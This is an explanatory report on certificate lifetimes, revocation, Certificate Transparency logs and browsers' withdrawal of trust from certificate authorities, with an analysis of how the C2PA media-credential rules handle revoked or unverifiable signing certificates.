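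TWCA, a Taiwanese CA, explained its abstention in a statement that the security researcher Scott Helme reproduces. It accepted that shorter certificate lifetimes reduce risk but thought cutting them from 100 days to 47 was too drastic, because nobody could show users how dangerous a 100-day certificate was. It also feared that websites unable to automate renewals would give up encryption. The ballot doesn't measure how many attacks the cut would prevent, so the case for 47 days is mostly reasoning about what could happen.

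### Six-day certificates

Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has let anyone request a much shorter-lived certificate, which lasts 160 hours, or just under seven days (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Such a certificate is meant not to need revoking. Housley, Okubo and Mandel (2024) explain in *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates*, the internet standard for this approach, that it expires in less time than it takes to detect a problem, report it and distribute the revocation. Industry rules let CAs leave revocation information out of these certificates, but in October 2026 Let's Encrypt still included the address of a CRL.

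A six-day certificate works much like OCSP Must-Staple. Both require a website to get something newly signed by its CA every few days, or browsers are supposed to reject its certificate. Most browsers ignored Must-Staple, but they already enforced expiration dates.

Six-day certificates remain a minority choice. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates last 90 days, and McPherrin says there is no plan to make six days the default. The default lifetime will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days in February 2028.

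### Automatic renewal

Someone who renews a certificate by hand once a year would have to renew it about eight times a year if certificates lasted 47 days, and more than once a week if they lasted six. In practice, a program on the server has to do this. It asks the CA for a new certificate, proves that it controls the web address, installs the certificate and repeats this before the certificate expires.

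Old settings can break automatic renewal. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) tells site owners to search their scripts for numbers such as 60, 80 and 83. A script that renews every 80 days works with a 90-day certificate, but with a 64-day certificate it would leave the site with an expired one for 16 days out of every 80. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing after two thirds of the lifetime, or using a feature that lets the CA tell the program when to renew. Owners also need their own alarm for failed renewals, because Let's Encrypt stopped sending warning emails in June 2025.

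Shorter certificate lifetimes leave less time to fix a failed renewal. If a program renews certificates after two thirds of their lifetime, the site's operator has 30 days to fix a problem with a 90-day certificate and 15 days with a 45-day one. Certbot, a renewal program from the digital-rights group EFF, renews certificates that last under ten days when half their lifetime is left. For a 160-hour certificate that leaves 80 hours, so a four-day CA outage would take some sites offline. Let's Encrypt's *Profiles* recommends six-day certificates only to people who "fully trust their automation".

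CRLite means less work for site owners, who only have to report the theft and replace the certificate, but more for the browser, which has to keep downloading updates. A browser that stopped updating in January won't have a record of a key stolen in March, but it will still refuse a certificate that expired in April.

### How long a stolen key stays useful

Suppose a thief copies a website's private key on the day the CA issues the certificate, and the owner, if they notice at all, takes ten days to do so. The CA then has 24 hours to revoke the certificate, and Firefox fetches new revocation data every 12 hours.

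| Certificate lifetime | Nobody notices, or the browser has no revocation data | Owner reports the theft on day 10 and the browser has CRLite |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 398 days | About 12 days |
| 47 days | 47 days | About 12 days |
| 160 hours | Under 7 days | Under 7 days |

These are worst cases. If the theft happens at a random point in the certificate's lifetime, the average is half the figure in the middle column. CAs can no longer issue 398-day certificates, but the last ones could remain valid until April 2027.

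CRLite helps most with long-lived certificates, and only if someone notices that the key was stolen and revokes the certificate. Heartbleed was front-page news, yet a month later most affected owners had not revoked their certificates. A 47-day certificate limits the damage even if the owner does nothing, provided the renewal program makes a new key each time. If the program reuses the old key, the thief can use the new certificate too, since the server sends it to every visitor.

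Shorter certificate lifetimes also help keep the filter small, because a revoked certificate can be removed once it expires. Schanck estimated that with a maximum lifetime of 90 days, Firefox could drop the large periodic download and use about 107 kB a day.

Short certificate lifetimes protect signed files less than they protect websites, because a forgery time-stamped before the certificate expires still passes verification afterwards. A shorter lifetime only narrows the period in which someone who steals the signing key can sign forgeries, which is why Sigstore's certificates for signing software and AI models last ten minutes.

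## What do public certificate logs catch, and what do they miss?

Revocation helps only when someone knows that a certificate is bad. A CA can make a mistake, or fall for a trick, and issue a valid certificate for a bank's website to a stranger. For years the bank had no reliable way to find out. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and made more than 500 fake certificates, which someone used to intercept traffic from Iran. Certificate Transparency, a response to that attack, is a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that CAs have issued. Google started the first log in March 2013, according to the project.

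### A log of eight certificates

Several organisations run logs, including Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt. A log's operator may add certificates at the end but may not change or remove any. So that outsiders can check this, the log's software arranges hashes in a tree and signs the top one, the root. Here is the tree for a log with eight certificates:

```
                    root
             /                \
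        h1234                  h5678
       /     \                /     \
     h12     h34            h56     h78
    /  \     /  \          /  \     /  \
   h1   h2  h3   h4       h5   h6  h7   h8
```

The bottom row has the hash of each certificate. Each entry above that row is the hash of the two entries below it joined together, so h34 is the hash of h3 and h4. Laurie's draft of the standard adds a 0 byte in front of a certificate before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate.

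Suppose someone has certificate 3 and wants to check that it is in the log. The log's server sends three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, which together make up an inclusion proof. The person's software then does the rest:

1. It hashes certificate 3 to get h3.
2. It joins h3 to h4 and hashes them to get h34.
3. It joins h12 to h34 and hashes them to get h1234.
4. It joins h1234 to h5678, hashes them, and compares the result with the signed root.

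If the root hash computed from the certificate and its proof matches the root hash the log signed, the certificate is in the tree. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes, just under 1 KB.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a monitor (a program that watches logs) saved yesterday's root, when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Today the server sends h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor checks that the first two combine to give yesterday's root and that all three combine to give today's. If the operator had replaced certificate 3 overnight, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of it would produce both roots.

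### The signed promise

Browsers could require an inclusion proof with every certificate, but the log would then have to add the certificate and sign a new root before the CA could issue it. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, calls this delay the big problem with the simple design. If a log signed one root a day, the average website would wait about 12 hours for its certificate.

Logs therefore immediately return a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The CA submits a precertificate, a copy of the certificate with a marker that makes it unusable, and then puts the SCTs it receives in the final certificate.

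Chrome requires signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two different organisations must run those logs. Firefox began enforcing a similar rule on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and on Android that November.

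The browser checks the SCTs with keys it already has and doesn't contact the logs, so an attacker has no query to block and a page still loads when a log is down. But Chrome does soft-fail in one case. If it has gone 70 days without an updated list of approved logs, it stops requiring SCTs, because otherwise it would reject good certificates that rely on logs missing from its old list. To exploit this, an attacker would have to block someone's updates for ten weeks.

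A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) doesn't prove that the log's operator added the certificate as promised, so somebody has to check afterwards. Google does some of this checking itself. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that tests whether logs are reachable, whether certificates appear in them and whether the trees are consistent.

### Somebody has to look

A log doesn't check who owns a website, so it accepts a wrongly issued certificate as readily as a proper one. The certificate gets its SCTs, and browsers accept it. The log can't revoke it, so somebody has to search the logs, recognise that the certificate is wrong and persuade the CA to revoke it. The revocation then has to reach browsers by the routes described earlier.

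Public logs exposed bad certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest CAs. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring company SSLMate, reported Symantec certificates he had found in the logs. Some were for example.com, whose owner hadn't authorised them, and others were for addresses such as test.com. Ayer's talk *Certificate Transparency* lists them among the blunders of CAs and points out that some gave the organisation name as "Test". Ayer had no connection with the addresses, and without public logs he would probably never have seen the certificates. Browsers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether.

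Certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed for much longer. Cloudflare runs a service there that turns website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Anyone who impersonated the service could see which sites people asked for and send them to the wrong machines. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates for the address between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it made them for internal testing and entered the address by mistake.

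Fina revoked five of the 12 certificates within about half an hour and four more within six weeks, but it kept issuing new ones. The other three had still not been revoked in September 2025, one after more than 100 days. By then the first certificate had been on the public record for 18 months.

Cloudflare runs logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet it missed these. Its monitoring system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had too many names and certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it hadn't turned alerts on for all of them because of the noise. Someone raised the certificates on the Hacker News forum on 1 September, and two people then filed reports with Cloudflare, but its staff misrouted both. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September finally got through. Cloudflare contacted Fina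 and Microsoft within 80 minutes, Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

Only software that relied on Fina was at risk. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate it. But Cloudflare can't see an interception close to the user, and it couldn't verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys.

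Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most programs that connect to such services don't require SCTs. The certificates would have worked in those programs even if Fina hadn't logged them. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome (2026) has required CAs in its root store to log every precertificate before issuing the corresponding certificate, even if the certificate is meant for other software. This rule wouldn't have covered Fina, which wasn't in Chrome's root store.

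### Logs that fail

In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas writes that Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its older logs kept everything in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each and cost nearly a million dollars a year. People downloading whole logs repeatedly overloaded them.

Newer logs store the tree as tiles, which are files of 256 hashes or certificates each. A finished tile never changes, so the operator can keep it in cheap file storage and servers around the world can hold copies. The log also adds a certificate to the tree before returning its SCT, so the SCT is no longer a promise to add the certificate within 24 hours. Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its old logs on 30 November 2025 and planned to shut down the last of them at the end of February 2026. Chrome at first required at least one SCT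 from an old-style log in case the new software failed. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025, *Discussion*) proposed dropping that rule, and Chrome's current policy no longer includes it.

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and October 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In six of those 16, the log had issued a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) but never added the certificate. In four others, the operator signed contradictory roots. Some of these were mistakes, such as reusing a real log's key for a test log.

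DigiCert had the worst recent run of log failures. Its Nessie 2025 log failed in March 2025 at about 880 million entries, and certificates were still missing from the tree days after DigiCert accepted them. DigiCert says its monitoring had sent alerts for more than a week before anyone acted, and blames alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues*). Chrome retired another DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, that July after unrecoverable errors. Tile-based logs can fail too. In September 2025, van Pelt retired a new one because a software bug had put incorrect data in two entries (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*).

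Website owners mostly didn't have to do anything when Chrome retired DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log. Ibarra Lopez (2025) explains in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that an SCT inside a certificate still counts after its log retires, as long as another SCT comes from a log still in good standing. A log that a browser hasn't approved yet is the more practical danger. Ayer found CAs issuing certificates that depended on two new DigiCert logs, which Chrome had approved but Apple had not, so the certificates didn't work on Apple devices.

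### What a log could show about cameras and AI generators

A similar log for C2PA could record the certificates that CAs issue for signing media, or it could record every signature.

If a CA on the C2PA trust list issued a certificate in Nikon's name to a stranger, Nikon could find it by searching a log of certificates. The log would not have exposed the forgery that led Nikon to revoke the Z6 III's certificate, because Horshack got a genuine camera to do the signing.

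A log of signatures could catch more, but only for some signers. Suppose a thief steals the key of an AI image service and signs a genuine news photograph with it to make it look AI-generated. If the service signs everything on its own servers, it can spot the extra signature by comparing the log with its own records. A camera maker can't do this because it doesn't know what photographs its customers have taken. Even the AI service would find the signature only if the thief logged it, which the thief would do only if validators refused unlogged files. That rule would cause trouble for photographers out of phone range, whose cameras couldn't reach a log. A certificate log avoids this problem because the CA can log the certificate before the camera uses it.

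A log's size depends on how camera makers issue certificates. If each camera has one, the log stays small. Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new key and certificate for every photo, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). If ten million phones each took five photos a day, they would use 50 million certificates a day, and within 18 days the log would pass the size at which Nessie failed. Operators can close a web log once its certificates expire, but investigators might need a camera log's old entries, because a time-stamped forgery still passes verification years later.

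Web certificates mostly name public websites, though logs also reveal the names of internal servers. DigiCert (2026) has logged all its public website certificates since June 2026, so a customer who wants to keep a server's name private needs a certificate from a private CA. A loss of privacy can do more harm to photographers, and *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) gives the example of someone documenting abuses by a hostile government. If a camera signs several photographs with the same certificate, anyone can link an anonymous photograph to one that the same person posted under their own name.

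Google chose single-use certificates to prevent a user's images from being linked, and Lynch and Hanna say that not even Google could link them. Paquin disagrees in part, because a certificate authority can always recognise a certificate that it issued. Google's assurance therefore depends partly on its policy of not recording information such as internet addresses, and outsiders can't check whether Google follows that policy. A public log could weaken the protection further. If a phone requested a batch of certificates, they might appear next to each other in the log, and anyone could guess that the photos signed with them came from one person.

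A website owner can search the logs for the site's name. A photographer whose phone uses a new certificate for each picture has no name to search for, so the manufacturer would have to do the searching. Google could easily look for certificates that named its camera app but came from another CA. It would be much harder to find one that its own CA had issued by mistake, among millions with the same product name.

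C2PA doesn't appear to require either kind of log. Its public trust list shows which CAs may issue certificates but not which certificates they have issued. Software signing has a precedent in Sigstore, whose CA, Fulcio, writes its certificates to a transparency log and obtains SCTs for them.

News organisations have something closer to a public record: a list of individual publishers' certificates kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. Under the policy that IPTC (2026) updated in November, a publisher must pass IPTC's identity check and have a certificate from a CA before it can join. If a CA mistakenly issued a certificate in a newspaper's name to an impostor, a validator that used the list would not find that certificate there, even if the newspaper had never noticed the mistake.

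## How have browsers withdrawn trust from a certificate authority?

A search of the logs can expose a bad certificate, which the CA can then revoke. But if a CA keeps making mistakes, or an intruder has taken over its systems, browser makers may distrust it, which means their browsers stop accepting any certificate it issues. Distrusting DigiNotar in 2011 blocked the forged certificates but also broke the websites of legitimate Dutch organisations. Browsers now usually reject only the certificates that a distrusted CA issues after a set date, which gives its customers time to switch to another CA.

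### DigiNotar, 2011

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT for the Dutch government, reconstructed the break-in at DigiNotar. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July. By 27 July it had revoked 332 forged certificates in three batches, according to the figures in Fox-IT's *Interim Report*, and believed it had contained the damage.

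DigiNotar had missed a certificate that worked for any address under google.com. For weeks, someone used it to send people in Iran to fake Google pages. The certificate's contents appeared on the public web on 28 August, and DigiNotar revoked it the next day.

Fox-IT estimated the number of victims from the queries that browsers had sent to DigiNotar's OCSP responder about the forged certificate. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is rough because several people can share an address and Internet Explorer 6 sent no queries. The queries reached the responder but didn't help, because DigiNotar didn't yet know it had anything to revoke.

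The investigators identified 531 forged certificates and could not rule out more. The intruder had full control of all eight CA servers and had tampered with the logs stored on them. The CA software may also have been able to produce a forgery with the same serial number and dates as a genuine certificate. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, so revoking such a forgery would have blocked the genuine certificate too. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* notes that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year.

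Google, Microsoft and Mozilla permanently blocked DigiNotar's certificates. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar had issued for government services, but it dropped the exemption within days. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the disruption and says DigiNotar was effectively out of business.

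### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec, whose brands included VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, was too large for browser makers to stop trusting immediately. In September 2015 Google found from the public logs that Thawte had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Symantec said it was an internal test. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

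Ayer's discoveries in January 2017, described earlier, reopened the case. Google concluded that Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, as gHacks' *Google* reports. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, Google first proposed lowering the maximum age of the Symantec certificates Chrome would accept, to 33 months in Chrome 59, 27 in Chrome 60 and 21 in Chrome 61. After a public debate that lasted until July, Google settled on a slower plan based on issue dates, which it announced in September in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

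| Chrome version | Release | Symantec certificates that Chrome stopped accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | March 2018 | Those from the old systems issued after 1 December 2017 |
| 66 | April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 |
| 70 | October 2018 | All the rest from the old systems |

Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 lost trust early because Google considered them the riskiest. They also predated the logging requirement, so outsiders had a less complete record of them. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the plan as a consensus among browser makers. When the plan was announced, Symantec had already agreed to sell its CA business to DigiCert, which could issue replacements from systems that browsers still trusted.

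Sites had about seven months before Chrome rejected the first large group of working certificates, but Google was still warning owners in April 2018 that their sites might already be failing.

### Why CAs put off revoking

Browser makers distrust a CA only as a last resort and would rather it revoke its own faulty certificates. The 24-hour deadline for revoking a certificate, described earlier, also applies if the CA can no longer rely on its check of who controls the web address. For most other faults, the CA has five days. To meet these deadlines, a CA may have to take its own customers' websites offline over a fault that has harmed nobody.

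On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in the code that checked whether a site's owner had forbidden it to issue certificates. The bug affected about three million certificates, or 2.6% of those Let's Encrypt had in use. By the deadline for revoking them, it had revoked about 1.7 million, almost all of which owners had already replaced. It chose to leave more than a million in place, arguing that breaking those sites would do more harm than the bug, and that the certificates would expire within 90 days anyway.

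DigiCert faced a similar problem in July 2024. For nearly five years, one of its methods of checking who controlled an address had left out an underscore that the rules require in a test record. On 29 July DigiCert told the 6,807 affected customers that it would revoke the 83,267 certificates involved within about 24 hours. A federal court in Utah granted Alegeus, a company that processes health-benefit payments, a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking the company's certificates for a week. DigiCert gave other customers until 3 August if they could show that a faster change would disrupt critical services.

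The order bound only DigiCert, so a browser maker could still have blocked Alegeus's certificates itself. None did, and the missing underscore was of very little use to an attacker.

Mozilla has since asked CAs, in its rules, to prepare for mass revocations, according to *Mass Revocation Preparedness*, a page by the Indian CA eMudhra. Some CAs still miss deadlines. In October 2025 the Chinese CA SHECA had not finished revoking a batch of certificates by its deadline and asked for eight more days, according to wangjiatai's *SHECA* (2025). Microsoft's CA also missed a five-day revocation deadline after an error that amounted to a typo. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* thread, one critic asked whether Microsoft was simply leaving the certificates in place and hoping to stay trusted.

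Many leaked keys never trigger the deadline for revocation, because nobody reports them to the CA. In *Private key leaks*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) examined 945,560 exposed private keys, including keys posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and matched 42,690 of them to certificates in the public logs. They found 2,622 certificates that were still valid and usable by anyone with the leaked key. CAs had revoked only 80, and had given key theft as the reason for just three. Chrome's short list of revocations relies on that reason, so it would miss most of those 80.

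### Entrust, 2024

Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, lost its place in Chrome largely because of how it handled such deadlines. In January 2020, it reported that it had failed to revoke a certificate with a compromised key within 24 hours. *Entrust considered harmful*, a critical history of its incidents, mocks Entrust for following other CAs' problems mainly through a discussion group because Entrust found the volume of reports on Mozilla's bug tracker too high.

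In March 2024, Entrust had a problem that looked minor. About 26,000 of its certificates of the stricter type lacked a required web link to its policies. Entrust kept issuing them for a time after learning of the fault, and it did not revoke the existing ones within five days because it thought doing so would disrupt customers without improving security.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced the decision to stop trusting Entrust on 27 June 2024. It said that six years of broken rules and unfulfilled promises to improve outweighed the value of keeping Entrust. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reports that Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers the events behind the decision had "no security implications".

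Wilkinson may well have been right about the missing link, which gave an attacker no way to impersonate anyone. Browser makers, however, were trying to judge what Entrust would do in a real emergency. Outsiders cannot test that in advance, but they can see whether a CA meets its deadlines when little is at stake. The argument is reasonable, though no one can show that Entrust would have handled a serious theft badly, and much of the burden fell on its customers.

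### A date that the CA cannot fake

Chrome refused any Entrust certificate issued after 11 November 2024, but it did not remove Entrust's roots, and older certificates kept working until they expired. Google had first set the cutoff at 31 October, then moved it to match a Chrome release. A site whose certificate ran until the following summer could wait until then to change certificate authorities.

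To apply a rule like this, a browser needs to know when the CA issued each certificate. The start date inside the certificate doesn't prove this, because the CA writes it. In 2016 Mozilla concluded that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates to get around a deadline for retiring an old hash function. When Mozilla distrusted WoSign that October, it still had to rely on the start dates, so it threatened to remove the CA completely if it found more backdating.

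Chrome now uses the dates in the signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from the public logs. For two CAs it distrusted in 2025, the cut-off was the last second of 31 July, UTC. Suppose one of them had tried to cheat:

1. On 20 August the CA signs a certificate and writes in a start date of 1 July.
2. Chrome requires SCTs, so the CA has to send the certificate to the logs. They return SCTs dated 20 August.
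3. Chrome takes the earliest SCT, sees that it is later than 31 July and shows a full-page warning instead of the site.

To get past this check, the CA would need only one log operator willing to sign a false date, since Chrome goes by the earliest SCT. But that date would not match the certificate's place in the log's public tree, and anyone who noticed could use the mismatch as evidence to have the log distrusted.

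Companies can override the limit on their own computers by installing the CA's root certificate there, which helps with internal networks. C2PA's rules also use date limits for CAs.

A date limit suits a CA that has been careless and may do worse in future. It would not have helped against the DigiNotar intruder, because the forged certificates already existed when browser makers learned of them, and a limit would have left them working.

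### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025

The two CAs in that example are Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest phone company, and Netlock, a Hungarian firm. Google announced the decision on 30 May 2025, two months before the cut-off. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives nearly the same reasons that Google gave for distrusting Entrust and doesn't mention an attack.

The decision had a wide effect in Taiwan because the government's own CA for websites sits under one of Chunghwa Telecom's roots. Taiwan's Control Yuan, which investigates the conduct of public bodies, found that the change affected thousands of government and public-service sites, and put Chrome's share of the browser market at 72%. That January, the Ministry of Digital Affairs had warned that if browsers stopped trusting the certificate of the state railway's booking site, passengers would see a warning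 and might take the real site for a scam. The Control Yuan criticised the ministry for failing to notice and manage the risk.

Older certificates still worked, so these sites were not cut off on 1 August. But each site had to find a new CA before its next renewal, and no Taiwanese body had a vote in the decision.

### eMudhra, 2026

In 2026 browser makers used both methods on one CA, eMudhra. On 17 October a researcher called Wayne told them he had the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediate certificates, and he proved it by signing a message with each key. An attacker with any one of these keys could have impersonated any website.

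eMudhra (2026) attributes the failure to a flawed step at a key-making ceremony on 30 April 2025, not a break-in. The step produced a second, weak set of keys, which the company published by mistake. Anyone could work out the private keys from the certificates. Two independent audits in about 18 months missed the flaw. eMudhra says the researcher reportedly found it with the help of AI tools.

Browser makers blocked the compromised intermediates without waiting for eMudhra to revoke them. Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, says Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had protected Firefox by 22:59 through OneCRL, its list of revoked intermediates. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a similar update to Chrome. That update blocked the keys themselves, so it also blocked the second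 certificates that another CA, Sectigo, had signed for some of them. Apple blocked the intermediates on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

Those blocks did customers little harm. eMudhra says the eight intermediates had never issued a certificate, and the public logs support this. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site set up to explain the incident, argues that attackers could not have fooled the main browsers, because these require proof that a certificate was logged and no log contained a certificate signed with the weak keys. Nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against the many other programs that don't require this proof.

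Other programs also took longer to fix. Jackson advised anyone who maintains a list of trusted CAs to block the eight intermediates, or to consider removing the roots above them if their software couldn't. Software that reliably checked for revocation and rejected certificates when it got no answer needed no change. Command-line tools on Macs, including some that developers use to download code, were not fixed until 9 November, more than three weeks after Firefox.

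Browser makers then removed the eMudhra root above the weak keys, so about 30,800 certificates belonging to one group of American customers had to be replaced. eMudhra moved the group to its other main root, G1. But browser makers were also asking how the company had handled its other keys, and Chrome Root Program (2026), in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, said the answers did not show that the danger was limited to the weak ones. Chrome decided to refuse G1 certificates first logged after 16 November.

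On 10 November eMudhra filed a report about eight more intermediates that it had just revoked. Their keys were strong but had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer, outside the hardware built to protect them. eMudhra gave the reason as "cessation of operation", and a commenter asked why the reason was not key compromise. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) found no reply to the question four days later.

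Firefox chose the same date limit as Chrome, but Microsoft scheduled G1's complete removal from Edge for 16 November, and Apple scheduled its own for 30 November. A G1 certificate issued in October would therefore keep working in Chrome and Firefox after it stopped working in Edge and Safari. Most site owners can't tell visitors which browser to use, so in practice they had to meet the earliest deadline. InCommon, which arranges certificates for American universities, asked its members to replace theirs by the end of 16 November. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* infers that InCommon's members are the group eMudhra had just moved to G1. If so, some universities had to change certificates twice in about a month.

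### Who decides

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft make these decisions. Each runs a list of trusted CAs, and a CA removed from the main lists can no longer sell certificates for public websites. DigiNotar collapsed, Symantec and Entrust sold their public certificate businesses, and eMudhra is leaving the market. None of these CAs could appeal to an independent body.

Browser makers publish their reasons, and much of the evidence is public before they act. CAs file incident reports on Mozilla's bug tracker, where anyone can question them. Because the process is open, Symantec could argue for a slower schedule, and outsiders could press eMudhra about its keys.

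It is harder to say whether browsers treat every CA alike. Entrust and Let's Encrypt both left faulty certificates in use past a deadline, over a million of them in Let's Encrypt's case, but only Entrust lost browsers' trust. Let's Encrypt had disclosed its bug at once and fixed it the same day, its certificates would soon expire, and it did not have Entrust's record of broken promises. But it was also far larger, so removing it would have broken many more websites. We cannot tell from the public record how much this influenced browsers' decisions.

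Browsers' power over CAs is tolerable partly because a website can usually replace its certificate quickly. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificates from any CA that uses a common type of key called P-256, even if the CA has done nothing wrong. The change is meant to help prepare the web for attacks by quantum computers. About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such a CA, according to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), but nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. Hurst expects most sites to get a new certificate at a normal renewal without noticing.

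If a validator stops accepting the CA that issued a camera's certificate, the photographer can't retake an existing picture with a new certificate, and a signature added later would not prove that the image came straight from the camera.

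## What do the C2PA rules say about credentials that are revoked, expired or cannot be checked?

A photograph usually outlasts the certificate used to sign it, so C2PA relies on trusted time-stamps to keep the signature valid after the certificate expires. Its rules are much looser about revocation. A validator doesn't have to check with the CA whether a certificate has been revoked, and if it checks and gets no reply, the manifest can still get the highest grade.

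Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, sets out these rules. Version 2.4 followed in April, but Golaszewski and colleagues say it addresses none of their concerns, one of which is that the revocation check is optional.

### Well-Formed, Valid and Trusted

C2PA defines three grades for a manifest, and each includes the one before it:

- **Well-Formed:** the contents follow the rules of the format.
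- **Valid:** nobody has changed the manifest since the signer signed it, the signature matches, the signing date falls within the certificate's dates, and no OCSP answer has led the validator to treat the certificate as revoked.
- **Trusted:** the signer's certificate also leads back to a CA on one of the validator's trust lists.

While checking a manifest, the validator records success, failure and informational status codes. A failure code accompanies a rejection. An informational code doesn't affect the manifest's grade.

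| Problem | Status code | Kind | Highest possible grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signature doesn't match | `claimSignature.mismatch` | Failure | Well-Formed |
| The certificate has expired and there is no trusted time-stamp | `claimSignature.outsideValidity` | Failure | Well-Formed |
| The CA has revoked the certificate | `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` | Failure | Well-Formed |
| The issuer is not on a trust list | `signingCredential.untrusted` | Failure | Valid |
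| The validator chose not to ask the CA | `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped` | Informational | Trusted |
| The CA didn't reply | `signingCredential.ocsp.inaccessible` | Informational | Trusted |
| The CA replied "unknown" | `signingCredential.ocsp.unknown` | Informational | Trusted |

C2PA treats other missing data more strictly. When a validator can't fetch a manifest stored on a remote server, it returns a failure code.

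Software that shows credentials to people should not display the contents of a manifest that isn't Valid. If it does, it must warn the viewer and must not attribute the contents to the signer. A skipped revocation check leaves the manifest Valid, so this rule doesn't require a warning.

The rules for untrusted issuers conflict. The definition of Valid doesn't mention the issuer, so a manifest signed with a home-made certificate could be Valid without being Trusted. But under the steps for checking a signature, the validator rejects the claim as soon as it can't find a trusted issuer, before it tests the signature, and a manifest can't be Valid unless its signature passes that test. Two validators could therefore both follow the text and grade the same file differently.

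### Stapling an answer at signing time

If the signer's certificate contains the address of an OCSP responder, the signing software should query it just before signing and store the answer in the file. It should do the same for any intermediate certificates. This adapts stapling from websites to files, so someone who opens a photograph years later doesn't need to contact the CA.

C2PA's specification recommends, but does not require, that a camera staple the certificate's revocation status and that the CA put a responder's address in the certificate. If both are missing, the validator has to treat the certificate as not revoked. Someone who steals the key to such a certificate can keep using it until the certificate expires or the validator stops trusting the CA.

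The signature does not cover the stapled answer, so anyone can remove the answer without breaking the signature. C2PA has no equivalent of Must-Staple that would make a missing answer suspicious.

C2PA forbids signing software from using CRLs because a validator would have to download a full list for every CA it came across, and a list could be too big to include in each file. Web CAs have moved the other way, from OCSP to CRLs.

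C2PA is right that nobody would want to attach a whole revocation list to every photograph. Its other objection is weaker now, because validators could download a compact file of revocations in advance, as Firefox does with CRLite. Golaszewski and colleagues add that CRLs protect privacy much better than OCSP does. A validator that holds the whole list never has to reveal which certificate it is checking.

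### What the validator does

When someone opens the photograph, the validator checks the signer's certificate like this:

1. If the certificate has no way to check its status, the validator treats it as not revoked.
2. Otherwise the validator looks in the file for a stapled answer, or for answers that editing software added later.
3. A stored "good" answer counts if the photograph has a valid time-stamp, and the stamped time falls either within the period the answer covers or before it.
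4. If no stored answer settles the matter, the validator may ask the CA.
5. If it doesn't ask, gets no reply or gets the reply "unknown", it records an informational code and continues.

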